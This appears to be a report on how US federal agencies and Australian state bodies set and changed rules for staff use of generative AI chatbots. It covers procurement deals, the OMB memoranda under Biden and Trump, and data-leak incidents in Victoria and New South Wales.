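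Acquisitions do much less to explain a later change at the department. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a revised directive on the department's general use of AI, in effect since September 2026. DHS kept a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance but let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including that ban. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that this would restrain an official who wanted one. DHS also removed or edited passages on equity and the environment.

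Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, awarded a $125 million contract that same month for services that would allow it to monitor a million people. The timing is the only evidence that the department wrote the waiver to suit the contract, and DHS had been working on the surveillance system with another company since at least 2020. An ICE spokesperson said that the agency would check the contractor's use of AI against the directive.

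### The Army and the Space Force

The Space Force paused its use of generative AI tools in September 2023. Nine months later, the U.S. Army issued its *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), which states that "commands are discouraged from banning the use of Gen AI tools" and asks them to weigh benefits against risks instead. Under the existing security rules, users remained responsible for what they typed into publicly accessible tools. Closed tools could process any data allowed by their accreditation, the military's formal security approval.

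This permission also came almost a year before the Army's chosen tool, the Enterprise LLM Workspace, went online in May 2025. In April 2025, the Army had decided to block NIPRGPT, an early government chatbot from the Air Force Research Laboratory, and some similar tools. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, explained that he thought the early tools had been valuable for training but was not comfortable with their security for personal data and, in a few cases, sensitive contract data.

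The official who signed the 2024 guidance publicly linked the block to what the older tools lacked, which is strong evidence for the purchase explanation. That explanation also fits the timing better than planned review does, because the guidance provided for a review by 1 October each year and the block came in April.

The Army's case also suggests that agencies don't simply trust government-run tools and distrust commercial ones. Garciga argued that commercial suppliers had already put a lot of work into security and record-keeping because banks and health companies face similar legal duties over their data, so the Army did not need to repeat it. The Army also updated its policies on records and freedom of information to cover AI, so a trustworthy tool had to help it answer public requests as well as keep secrets.

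Weeks after the Army blocked NIPRGPT, the Coast Guard recommended it to its own members and allowed them to enter controlled unclassified information. The two services may have disagreed because they needed the tool for different work. Whether a tool is trusted therefore depends on the agency, and no one could have predicted both decisions from a government-wide list of safe tools.

### The low-price deals of August and September 2025

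Until August 2025, agencies that wanted a commercial chatbot under contract mostly had to arrange it themselves. GSA then signed agreements for the whole government through a purchasing programme called OneGov. On 5 August it added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts from which agencies can order, as GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reports. The next day, GSA (2025) announced the first low-price deal, which gave agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for a nominal fee. Five more low-price deals followed within seven weeks.

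| Agreement | Announced in 2025 | Product | Price and term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA and OpenAI | 6 August | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for one year |
| GSA and Anthropic | 12 August | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency for up to one year |
| GSA and Google | 21 August | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency, valid through 2026 |
| GSA and Microsoft | 2 September | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Free for up to 12 months for customers with the G5 licence |
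| GSA and Meta | 22 September | Llama models | Free |
| GSA and xAI | 25 September | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency for 18 months |

The arrangement with Meta differs from the others because its Llama models are publicly available. An agency can run them on its own systems and keep full control of the data, so a Llama chatbot could be an in-house tool. Anthropic's offer extended to Congress and the courts, and GSA said that the government version of Claude was suitable for sensitive unclassified work. The government removed Claude in 2026 despite the signed deal.

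The deals made contracted tools cheap, but each agency still had to decide what its staff could do with them, including what information they could enter. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, gave employees two AI tools in September 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that both came from GSA's agreements, and that OPM had added Copilot to its existing Microsoft subscription at no cost. Her statement is evidence that the deals widened access at one agency.

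*AI Tools for HHS* (2026), in the Indian Health Service's newsletter, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services had cleared ChatGPT and Gemini for staff to use daily, but only through two official links. Both approved versions run in environments authorised at the highest level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Staff may enter sensitive data but not personal information, patient records or confidential commercial information.

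In 2023, the Administration for Children and Families, part of HHS, told staff to keep personal and health data out of chatbots. That restriction was still in force in March 2026, even for contracted tools. DHS, by contrast, allowed personal data in DHSChat. With a secure tool, an agency can allow more kinds of information, but it still decides which ones.

The Energy Department temporarily blocked ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*, and a spokesperson said the block gave officials a chance to remind staff of existing rules. The department's later policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers both external and in-house tools and commits the department to using the technology responsibly. The department approved it on 29 December, the deadline that OMB's memorandum M-25-21 had set for such policies.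 That deadline explains the timing better than the summer's deals do.

### Interior and the boundary inside a product

The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed on 18 February 2026, centers on a "trust boundary", a security perimeter around data. Tools that the department licenses and runs in its managed IT systems generally sit inside an approved boundary. Staff may use those tools with sensitive data, such as personal information, procurement material, internal drafts and controlled unclassified information. Putting the same data into a tool outside the boundary counts as a leak.

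The rules on sensitive data can differ within a single product. Some assistants have a "work" mode that draws on an employee's own email and files, and a "web" mode that sends the prompt over public networks to search the internet. The department allows sensitive data, such as a confidential contract, in the work mode if officials have authorised and configured it for that purpose, but not in the web mode. A list of approved products would not show this distinction, and staff must notice which mode they are in to follow the rule.

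Interior kept public tools as well. Staff may use them with non-sensitive data, even through personal free accounts, unless other guidance forbids it, though the department recommends tools inside its boundary. This weakens the prediction that an agency with a trusted tool will either block public ones or bring them under contract. DHS and Interior both had a trusted tool, but DHS replaced the commercial tools and Interior kept them. Something else must explain the difference, possibly a different view of how reliably staff can judge whether a document is sensitive. Interior leaves that judgement to users, who go by the document's markings or ask for guidance.

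### When permission came first

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, encouraged agencies not to ban generative AI outright, as FedScoop noted at the time. This was well before most agencies had a chatbot under contract. The clause should have had little effect if agencies relaxed their rules only after acquiring trusted tools, but its actual effect is hard to determine. DHS signed its permissive memo six days before the order. Hysen said that the department had used the order and a related OMB draft in preparing the memo, and that officials had worked with the White House beforehand and anticipated some of the requirements. The order may therefore have shaped the DHS rule before it was signed.

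The order's link to the Army's guidance is weaker. Both advise against bans, but the order is not among the 15 references listed in the guidance. GSA's block stayed in force for months after the order. GSA could argue that this was not a blanket ban, because staff could apply for exceptions. A cautious agency could therefore restrict access heavily and still claim to comply with a clause against outright bans.

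Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before DHS withdrew the commercial tools and the Army blocked NIPRGPT. Both decisions would probably have been acceptable under the order anyway, because neither was an outright ban on generative AI and staff at both agencies still had approved chatbots.

Purchases explain the rules on sensitive information much better. GSA, DHS and Interior allowed non-public information only in tools that they ran or had approved for it, and the Army used a closed tool's accreditation to decide what data it could process. DHS is the best example because it allowed public information in commercial tools first and non-public information only with DHSChat. Agencies could let staff try chatbots on harmless material with little more than willing leaders and some training, but they did not allow internal documents until they had a tool they trusted.

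Causation also ran the other way in some cases, when experience with AI helped lead to acquisitions that then made new rules possible. After its commercial trial, DHS knew that thousands of employees wanted such tools. At GSA, developers learned from an early chatbot that staff needed other ways to use the models. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, later said that GSA had launched the low-price deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long procurement.

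From 2025 on, the effects of acquisitions are also hard to separate from those of politics. GSA presented its agreement with OpenAI, like most of the others, as support for the president's AI Action Plan. The purchases may have allowed agencies to relax their rules, but the White House wanted both the purchases and wider use of AI. The effect of DHSChat is easier to isolate because DHS launched it before the change of administration.

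### From staff rules to supplier terms

In 2023 GSA addressed the risk of leaks by restricting what its employees could do, and it now proposes to restrict suppliers as well. A draft contract clause, summarized by PubKGroup (2026), would apply when a language model processes government data, with exceptions for some embedded products and incidental uses. Suppliers could not use the data to train models or for commercial purposes, and they would have to report incidents within 72 hours. The government would own its data and anything a supplier developed specially for it. The draft would also require models to be truthful and politically neutral, which is unrelated to leaks.

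GSA first published the clause in January 2026 and narrowed it after comments from industry, with a second round of comments due by 3 August. If agencies adopt it, they will have less reason to bargain separately over what a supplier may do with their data, and they could focus their staff rules on which tool to use and how to check the results. The clause would not apply to a free account that an employee opens at home, because no contract covers that account.

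The way agencies pay has also changed. Under a new agreement that GSA expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, agencies pay OpenAI for the amount of text their staff process, at a 50% discount and with no minimum order. The agreement runs for 27 months and includes GSA's own terms for safeguarding data. Under the earlier nominal annual fee, an extra query cost an agency almost nothing, so security rules were the main limit on staff use. Usage charges give agencies a financial reason to set limits. For tools that charge by usage, Interior's policy already suggests writing efficient prompts, capping output and monitoring consumption.

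## Change of administration: the White House budget office memoranda

From 2025 on, the effects of purchases and politics are hard to separate at any single agency. They are easier to separate in the memoranda of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which published two versions of the same memorandum 53 weeks apart, one under President Biden and one under President Trump. Both versions cover the same agencies and use the same definition of AI, so their differences give a fair idea of how much of the guidance depends on who is president.

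### From Executive Order 14110 to the rewrite

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These included consulting the public, checking data quality, giving notice that AI is in use and having a person reconsider adverse decisions. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace many of these practices to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that the White House science office had published a year earlier. OMB released a draft two days after the order, so its staff must have started work before Biden signed it.

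After public comment, OMB published the final memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. It set minimum practices for two kinds of AI use. A use was "rights-impacting" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services, and "safety-impacting" if the output could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the practices to both kinds or stop using the AI. In September 2024 OMB added a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-24-18, which tied AI contracts to the same practices.

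When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The White House budget office (OMB) memoranda survived because the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, according to the think tank Brookings' commentary *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise both memoranda as needed to fit the new policy, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. OMB issued the replacements, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing, on 3 April, ten days late. In July, Trump signed another order, against what he called "woke AI", and OMB carried it out with a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December.

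### Why the rewrite looks political

The cause of this revision is unusually well documented. The president ordered it in writing and set a deadline, and the White House (2025) announced that OMB had made it "at the direction of the Executive Order". Lynne Parker, the second-ranking official in the White House science office, promised that the new memoranda would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Greg Barbaccia, from the office of the federal chief information officer, said that agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes.

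Barbaccia's remark probably did not rest on much experience with the minimum practices. They had been due for less than two months when Trump ordered the rewrite and for four months when OMB replaced them, which left little time to find out whether they slowed anyone down. The announcement included no figures on delays and no mention of a leak, error or new model. If Biden's party had kept the White House, OMB probably would not have replaced a one-year-old memorandum in April 2025.

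The new president's priorities also show in what OMB removed. Trump's January order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". OMB dropped M-24-10's requirements that chief AI officers promote equity and inclusion and that the AI boards of large agencies include someone responsible for equity. It also dropped its advice that buyers consider the carbon emissions of the data centres behind an AI service. Friedler and Selbst found that the words "equity" and "bias" had disappeared from the text.

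In its database of national AI policies, the OECD calls the January order a "fundamental reorientation" of federal policy away from Biden's emphasis on managing risk. On this reading, the president controls the guidance that binds agencies and can order a memorandum that reverses an earlier one.

### The two memoranda compared

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), groups all uses that need safeguards into one category, "high-impact AI". The table compares its main provisions with those of the 2024 memorandum.

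| Provision | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact | Merged |
| AI that fails the minimum practices | Stop using it, from 1 December 2024 | Stop using it, from 3 April 2026 | Kept, with a later deadline |
| Testing before use | Required | Required | Kept |
| Human review and appeals | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required for all high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept |
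| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped outside pilots |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups and reduce them | Cover civil rights in the impact assessment and in monitoring | Specific tests dropped |
| Consulting the public | Seek out affected communities | Offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate | Loosened |
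| Elections and education on the list of presumed cases | Listed | Not listed | Dropped |
| Small pilots | Subject to the minimum practices | Exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them | Loosened |
| Chief AI officer | Required | Required | Kept |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly | Yearly | Kept |
| American AI | No preference | Agencies should use as much of it as possible | Added |
| Policy on generative AI | Not requested | Due within 270 days | Added |

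M-24-10 set out fifteen minimum practices, and the new memorandum has seven, according to the full text in AGORA's database, *Memo 25-21* (2025). Part of the reduction comes from merging practices. For example, OMB combined the duties to monitor a system, re-evaluate its risks and reduce any new ones, and it made the independent review part of the impact assessment.

Merging the two categories also added two duties for AI systems that affect only safety. Six of the fifteen practices had applied only to rights-impacting AI. OMB kept two of them, appeals and public feedback, in weaker form and extended both to every high-impact use. It dropped the other four, which were notice, opting out, the assessment of unequal effects and continued monitoring for discrimination.

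The loss of notice probably matters most to the people affected by the AI's use. Suppose an agency uses AI to score disability benefit applications and rejects a claimant because of a low score. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell the claimant about the AI, provide a contact and explain any right of appeal. The claimant could also have asked for a person to handle the case where practicable. Under M-25-21, the claimant should still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but the agency is no longer required to mention the AI. Claimants who don't know that a model scored their application have less reason to challenge the score.

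OMB narrowed the requirements on discrimination but did not remove them. Agencies must still describe what their data contains about legally protected groups, consider effects on civil rights and plan how to reduce "unlawful discrimination". They no longer have to compare a system's accuracy across groups and correct harmful differences whether or not the law forbids them.

Later in April 2025 Trump signed an order rejecting the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects on a group even if nobody intended them. The doctrine is meant to cover cases such as a fraud detector that flags far more claims from Black applicants without using race as an input. Officials who follow the president's view may conclude that such a system does not discriminate unlawfully. Friedler and Selbst reject that view of the law and argue that disparate impact matters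 much more for algorithms than intentional discrimination does.

OMB also keeps a list of uses that it presumes to be high-impact unless an agency shows otherwise. The 2025 version no longer includes elections and voting systems, or education uses such as detecting cheating, influencing admissions and monitoring students online. It also omits several other earlier entries, including detecting emotions, screening tenants, imitating a person's voice without consent and making recommendations on adoption or child custody.

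A use missing from the list is still covered if it meets the general definition. That definition still mentions access to education, so AI that decides who may enroll in a federal programme would probably count, but a tool that only checks for plagiarism might not. The definition does not mention voting, although an agency could treat an election system as a matter of civil rights or critical infrastructure.

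The presumption became narrower and easier to overturn. In 2024 it applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" a decision on the list. Since 2025 it has applied only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. Under the 2024 rules, only the chief AI officer could overturn the presumption, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report this to OMB within 30 days. Now an "appropriate agency official" can overturn it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the paperwork on request.

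A few provisions became stricter. Someone must now sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use. Large agencies had 180 days to publish an AI strategy, half the time they got in 2024. The entry on live translation now applies even when a competent interpreter is present, which it did not in 2024.

The new preference for American products applies to what agencies buy. OMB declares it US policy "to buy American" and to maximize the use of AI developed and produced in the country. Most of the chatbots agencies had approved came from American companies, so the clause probably had little immediate effect on staff.

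### Generative AI in the two memoranda

Neither memorandum gives officials guidance on what to type into a chatbot. Both deal mainly with AI that informs decisions about people, and most everyday uses of a chatbot fall outside the high-risk categories. Drafting an email, for example, is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone. However, both lists of high-risk uses include translating a legally binding letter, which a chatbot can do.

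In M-24-10, OMB recommended that agencies look for beneficial uses of generative AI and set up "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms" so that staff could use it without undue risk. It also encouraged them to write contracts that required suppliers to provide the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) and, where feasible, models that could label their output as AI-generated. Agencies were to look for discriminatory, misleading or inflammatory answers.

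In M-25-21, OMB reused the phrase about safeguards in a new instruction that agencies should have a policy on the acceptable use of generative AI within 270 days. It is a little unclear how binding this was, because the sentence uses "should" but appears in a list of things agency heads "must" do. GAO reads it as a requirement. OMB did not repeat the advice on red-teaming generative AI.

The change of president indirectly affected the rules that ordinary staff read. The White House led agencies to write or revise policies in 2025 but let them decide which tools and what information to allow, so both cautious and permissive policies could comply.

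### The case for continuity

Friedler and Selbst accept that the new president caused the rewrite, but they find the similarities between the two memoranda more striking than the differences. The 2024 memorandum has 34 pages and about 14,700 words, and its replacement has 25 pages and about 9,700 words. Both require agencies to identify the uses of AI that can do serious harm, follow minimum practices for them, and stop any use that does not meet them. OMB also kept the officials and public reports meant to enforce these requirements.

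They identify two real changes, a weaker concern with discrimination and a move away from individual rights, such as notice, towards managing risk inside the agency. They decline to guess at a motive for many smaller cuts. In 2024, for instance, an agency had to show that AI suited a task better than the alternatives, while the 2025 text calls for a comparison with existing processes. That could mean the administration cared less about the comparison, or that an editor wanted fewer words. In 2024 agencies had to be taught how to assess AI for the first time, and by 2025 they no longer needed some of that teaching.

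Brookings similarly concludes that, because the chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories all remained, agencies' earlier spending on them would keep its value under the new president. Brookings lists the public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement, but M-24-10 already included it, which makes the case for continuity slightly stronger.

Friedler is not a neutral observer. She worked in the Biden White House, co-wrote the AI Bill of Rights and contributed to M-24-10, and the article ends by praising that memorandum's lasting legacy. She might like to believe that the work survived, but the article also records what was lost, and the two texts support its comparison on the main points.

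Some of the continuity came from the people involved. Parker, who presented the new memoranda for Trump, had run a White House AI office under Biden and had worked on AI in Trump's first administration. Friedler and Selbst also mention a practical motive. The law required public comment on the original, and officials who kept most of the text would have had less reason to seek comment again.

#### What the law required

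A good part of the guidance survived because Congress had required it. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, with public input and attention to bias and civil rights. Congress repeated the requirement in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, because OMB had still not met it, and added a requirement for public inventories. The 2022 act also referred OMB to the principles in Executive Order 13960, which Trump had signed in December 2020 and Biden never revoked. OMB could therefore rewrite the memorandum in 2025 but could not withdraw it without a replacement. It also could not drop civil rights entirely, which may be why the subject survives in such general terms. The 2020 act also requires agencies to publish plans every two years until 2036.

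Other provisions had weaker legal protection because Trump had revoked the Biden order that required chief AI officers and the minimum practices. The earlier Trump order did call for an official in each agency to coordinate work on AI, but that is a lesser role than a senior chief AI officer. The duty to stop non-compliant use seems to have survived because the new administration wanted it or at least did not object. Its survival is evidence against the view that the guidance simply follows the president, since a White House hostile to every Biden-era safeguard would have removed this one first.

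Friedler and Selbst offer a structural explanation. Agencies reported more than two thousand uses of AI in 2024, from spotting invasive bullfrogs to estimating veterans' risk of suicide. No central office could write rules for each use, and a list of principles would leave agencies unsure what to do, so a government needs something between the two. Canada addresses the same problem with a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and higher scores bring stricter conditions. The choice between these designs has little to do with party politics.

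This explains why OMB kept the framework, but it explains less well why OMB kept each item in it. The government can have a common procedure for risky AI with or without a duty to notify people. Most of what OMB dropped was politically sensitive or let individuals demand something from an agency, and neither the statutes nor the need for a common procedure protected it.

### Purchasing and "woke AI"

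M-25-22, the new purchasing memorandum, still required agencies to consider risk before buying, encourage competition and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. According to Brookings, it also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. In 2024 OMB had only advised agencies to consider such terms. The administration had promised fewer restrictions, but this change made the rules on data stricter, and it addressed the worry behind the first chatbot rules of 2023. The memorandum applies to purchases that agencies put out to tender after 1 October 2025.

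The July 2025 order was a clearer break. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that Trump wanted to keep the government from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and that the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion among them.

To carry it out, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, sets two conditions for the large language models that agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", meaning it answers factual questions accurately and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier could therefore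 probably meet part of the second condition by disclosing such judgements.

New contracts must include both conditions. The supplier has to hand over its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, instructions for users, and a way to report bad output. If an agency plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public, it can ask for more:

- the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and the kinds of output it filters out
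- the results of bias tests, for example with pairs of prompts on political topics
- any training that took place outside the United States, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator

A paired test might ask the model for a speech in favour of a tax rise and another against it, then compare how readily and how well it writes each. Agencies should also make the conditions material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

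In both 2024 and 2025, OMB suggested asking suppliers for tests that would reveal the kind of bias the administration worried about, which was discriminatory output under Biden and political slant under Trump. M-26-04 is the best evidence in the series that the content of guidance follows the president. Brookings could not have taken this memorandum into account, because it was issued after Brookings wrote in May 2025.

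The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to provide employees with a way to report answers that violate the two principles. It expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. M-25-21 has no expiry date.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the memorandum's aim but doubts its enforcement. Suppliers largely assess themselves, and the memorandum does not call for independent evaluation. For existing contracts, OMB only recommends that agencies add the conditions "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend a contract. GSA had signed most of its chatbot deals a few months before the memorandum. Its 18-month deal for xAI's Grok could therefore run into 2027 unchanged, though the rule should cover OpenAI's new agreement of October 2026.

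Grok is Hickok's main example. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told OMB that buying Grok broke Trump's July order, citing output about a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. Hickok campaigns on this subject, and OMB exempts national security systems, which may cover some of the military use. Even so, a neutrality rule ought to settle complaints of this kind. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok had seen none by late March 2026.

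### Inventories, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or safely discontinue it. The same duty had formally applied from December 2024 until OMB replaced M-24-10, so the new memorandum gave agencies another year. OMB also dropped the one-off extensions that agencies had been required to justify and request individually.

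Outsiders can check compliance through the yearly inventories and the public summaries of waivers. The conditions for a waiver hardly changed. A chief AI officer may still waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Each waiver must be renewed yearly and reported to OMB within 30 days. Waivers under the Homeland Security directive of September 2026 must follow government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact uses there.

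Hickok reports that soon after Trump's return, the administration removed the existing inventories of AI uses from AI.gov, which then listed 2,133 uses outside the military and intelligence agencies. OMB kept the publication requirement in M-25-21, but the government had published nothing by the November 2025 deadline. By late March 2026, some agencies had posted updates, but the combined inventory was still incomplete. The updates from Homeland Security and the health department showed many more uses of language models.

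That was nine days before the deadline for the minimum practices, so it shows how agencies handled reporting but not whether they later switched any system off. Congress had required the inventories, which explains why they stayed in the memorandum, but the requirement did not get them published on time. Hickok notes that OMB's original guidance was due in June 2021, so it arrived nearly three years late, and most of that delay came under a president who favoured the guidance.

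Confusion may explain some of the delay. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and suppliers struggle with AI guidance added to the ordinary purchasing rules, especially in working out when to assess a system's risks. It describes M-25-21 as more flexible than its predecessor and more dependent on the agencies. That flexibility gives agencies more ways to comply, but makes it harder for outsiders to say that an agency has not complied.

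### The removal of Claude

In February 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. GSA had signed a government-wide deal for Claude six months earlier.

This was a more direct form of political control than any of the memoranda. The same president was in office when the government approved the tool and when it dropped it, so a change of administration cannot have caused the reversal. The president also did not need to rewrite any guidance, because an agency could remove the tool from its approved list and leave its rules on personal data and approved tools unchanged.

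The preference for American AI did not protect Anthropic, although it is an American company. The dispute was over what the government could do with the models, not the neutrality that M-26-04 requires. Grok stayed in use despite a complaint based on the president's order. In early 2026, the president's relations with the suppliers were a better guide than OMB's memoranda to which chatbots federal staff would still have by the summer.

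## Leaks and errors: when incidents led to stricter rules

The White House mostly eased the rules on AI in 2025, but leaks and errors should push officials toward stricter ones. A government can tolerate a risk for years while the harm is hypothetical. Once someone has been harmed, a minister has to explain what will stop it from happening again, and a stricter rule is the easiest answer.

Political scientists call such an incident a focusing event, meaning a sudden harm that forces an issue onto the agenda. John Kingdon popularised the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and Thomas Birkland defined it more narrowly in *After Disaster* (1997). Under Birkland's definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of worse, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public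 at about the same time. An oil spill meets all these conditions. Because officials can't settle the matter quietly before the public hears of it, critics have an opening to demand new rules.

AI incidents often don't meet the timing condition. Pasting a file into a chatbot causes no visible damage, so the agency is usually the first to find out and can choose when to tell people. In three of the four cases below, more than six months passed between the use of ChatGPT and the official or press report that disclosed it.

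### A court report in Victoria

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court, which was deciding whether a young child needed protection. The parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), later investigated. According to its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the court report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later cited the same doll as one of the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development.

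A team manager approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing noticed its strange language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew and replaced the report, and neither the child protection service nor the court changed its decisions about the child.

The case involved both an error and a leak, the two worries behind the first rules of 2023. The false text made a dangerous home look safer, and OVIC concluded that the worker had also given OpenAI the family's names and other personal details. The worker denied entering names, and nobody could check because the department's logs recorded who had opened the ChatGPT website but not what they had typed.

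The department had no rule on generative AI at the time. It pointed to its general technology policy, its code of conduct and three briefings for managers in May 2023. OVIC replied that staff could not have worked out from these how to use a new kind of tool.

The department issued its first guidance on generative AI on 25 October 2023. It told staff to keep client and case information out of public tools and not to use the tools at all for child protection queries. The guidance looks like a response to the incident, but the link is uncertain because OVIC gives no date for the lawyer's discovery, and the department did not report the matter to the regulator until December. The two "critical rules" in the guidance also nearly match the "golden rules" that federal agencies published four weeks later, so the department may instead have been working from advice already in circulation.

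On 3 September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use web-based text generators for work, and to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly. The department also had to scan for and block similar tools as they appeared, keep the blocks in place until 5 November 2026, and send OVIC four reports on how well they were working. Ignoring such an order is a criminal offence.

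OVIC wrote that in child protection the risks were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". The evidence that the incident led to the rule is unusually strong, because OVIC named the incident as its grounds in a legal notice that the department could have challenged before a tribunal.

The order also covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, though nobody had accused the worker of using it. A contract can stop a supplier from reusing what staff type, but it can't stop the tool from misreading a case file. Peta McCannon, the head of the department, agreed that even "secure and sanctioned" tools put data quality at risk if staff don't check the output properly. The purchase explanation fits leaks much better than errors, and after an error a regulator may restrict contracted tools as well.

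The department probably would not have blocked AI tools on its own. It could already block websites but had not blocked any AI tool, even after an internal review of 796 cases from the worker's unit found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. Its logs also showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT site in the second half of 2023. When the chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, ten replied. McCannon still called the court report an isolated incident. The same facts led the department to write guidance and the regulator to order a block, which suggests that the strictness of a new rule depends on whether someone outside the agency has the power to insist on it, as well as on the severity of the incident.

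OVIC's advice to the whole Victorian public sector changed over the same period. According to the version history in OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), the regulator first issued a statement on ChatGPT in February 2024, two months after it learned of the court report. It extended the advice to all publicly available tools in March 2025, and in June 2026 it clarified what it expects of agencies that use AI in making decisions. The current text cites the investigation as an example of the privacy problems, but the version history doesn't give reasons for the changes.

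OVIC still tells agencies to enter only information that is already public or approved for release, a limit the federal government dropped in October 2025. Handling a case like this gave OVIC a reason to keep the limit, but as a privacy regulator it might well have kept it anyway.

### A spreadsheet of flood victims in New South Wales

Unlike the Victorian worker, a contractor in New South Wales broke a specific rule when they uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025. The spreadsheet came from a state programme that offered to buy, raise or help rebuild homes around Lismore damaged in the 2022 floods. It had more than 12,000 rows and included applicants' names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. The NSW Reconstruction Authority, which had collected the data, first estimated that the breach affected up to 3,000 people, and its *Resilient Homes Program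 data breach* later gave the number as 2,031.

The authority's monitoring systems detected the file, but identifying its contents took months. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the contractor had used a personal account and at first handed over the wrong files. Janelle Saffin, the minister responsible, was formally told on 7 July. The public learned of the breach on 6 October, which iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* noted was a public holiday. State law requires agencies to notify people as soon as practicable when a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. Saffin later told a parliamentary hearing that the delay "wasn't satisfactory".

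An executive of the authority told the same hearing that the upload had breached the state government's IT policies. Cyber Security NSW (2023) had already told state employees in October 2023 to address privacy and security risks before using generative AI and to fact-check the output of public tools.

After the breach, the NSW Reconstruction Authority changed how it enforced its rules more than the rules themselves. It issued guidance on unapproved AI tools, which it announced in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to such tools. It also limited manual downloads from its core systems and added AI to its privacy plan. Saffin ordered an independent review, which called for stronger policies, clearer lines of decision-making and more regular data security checks.

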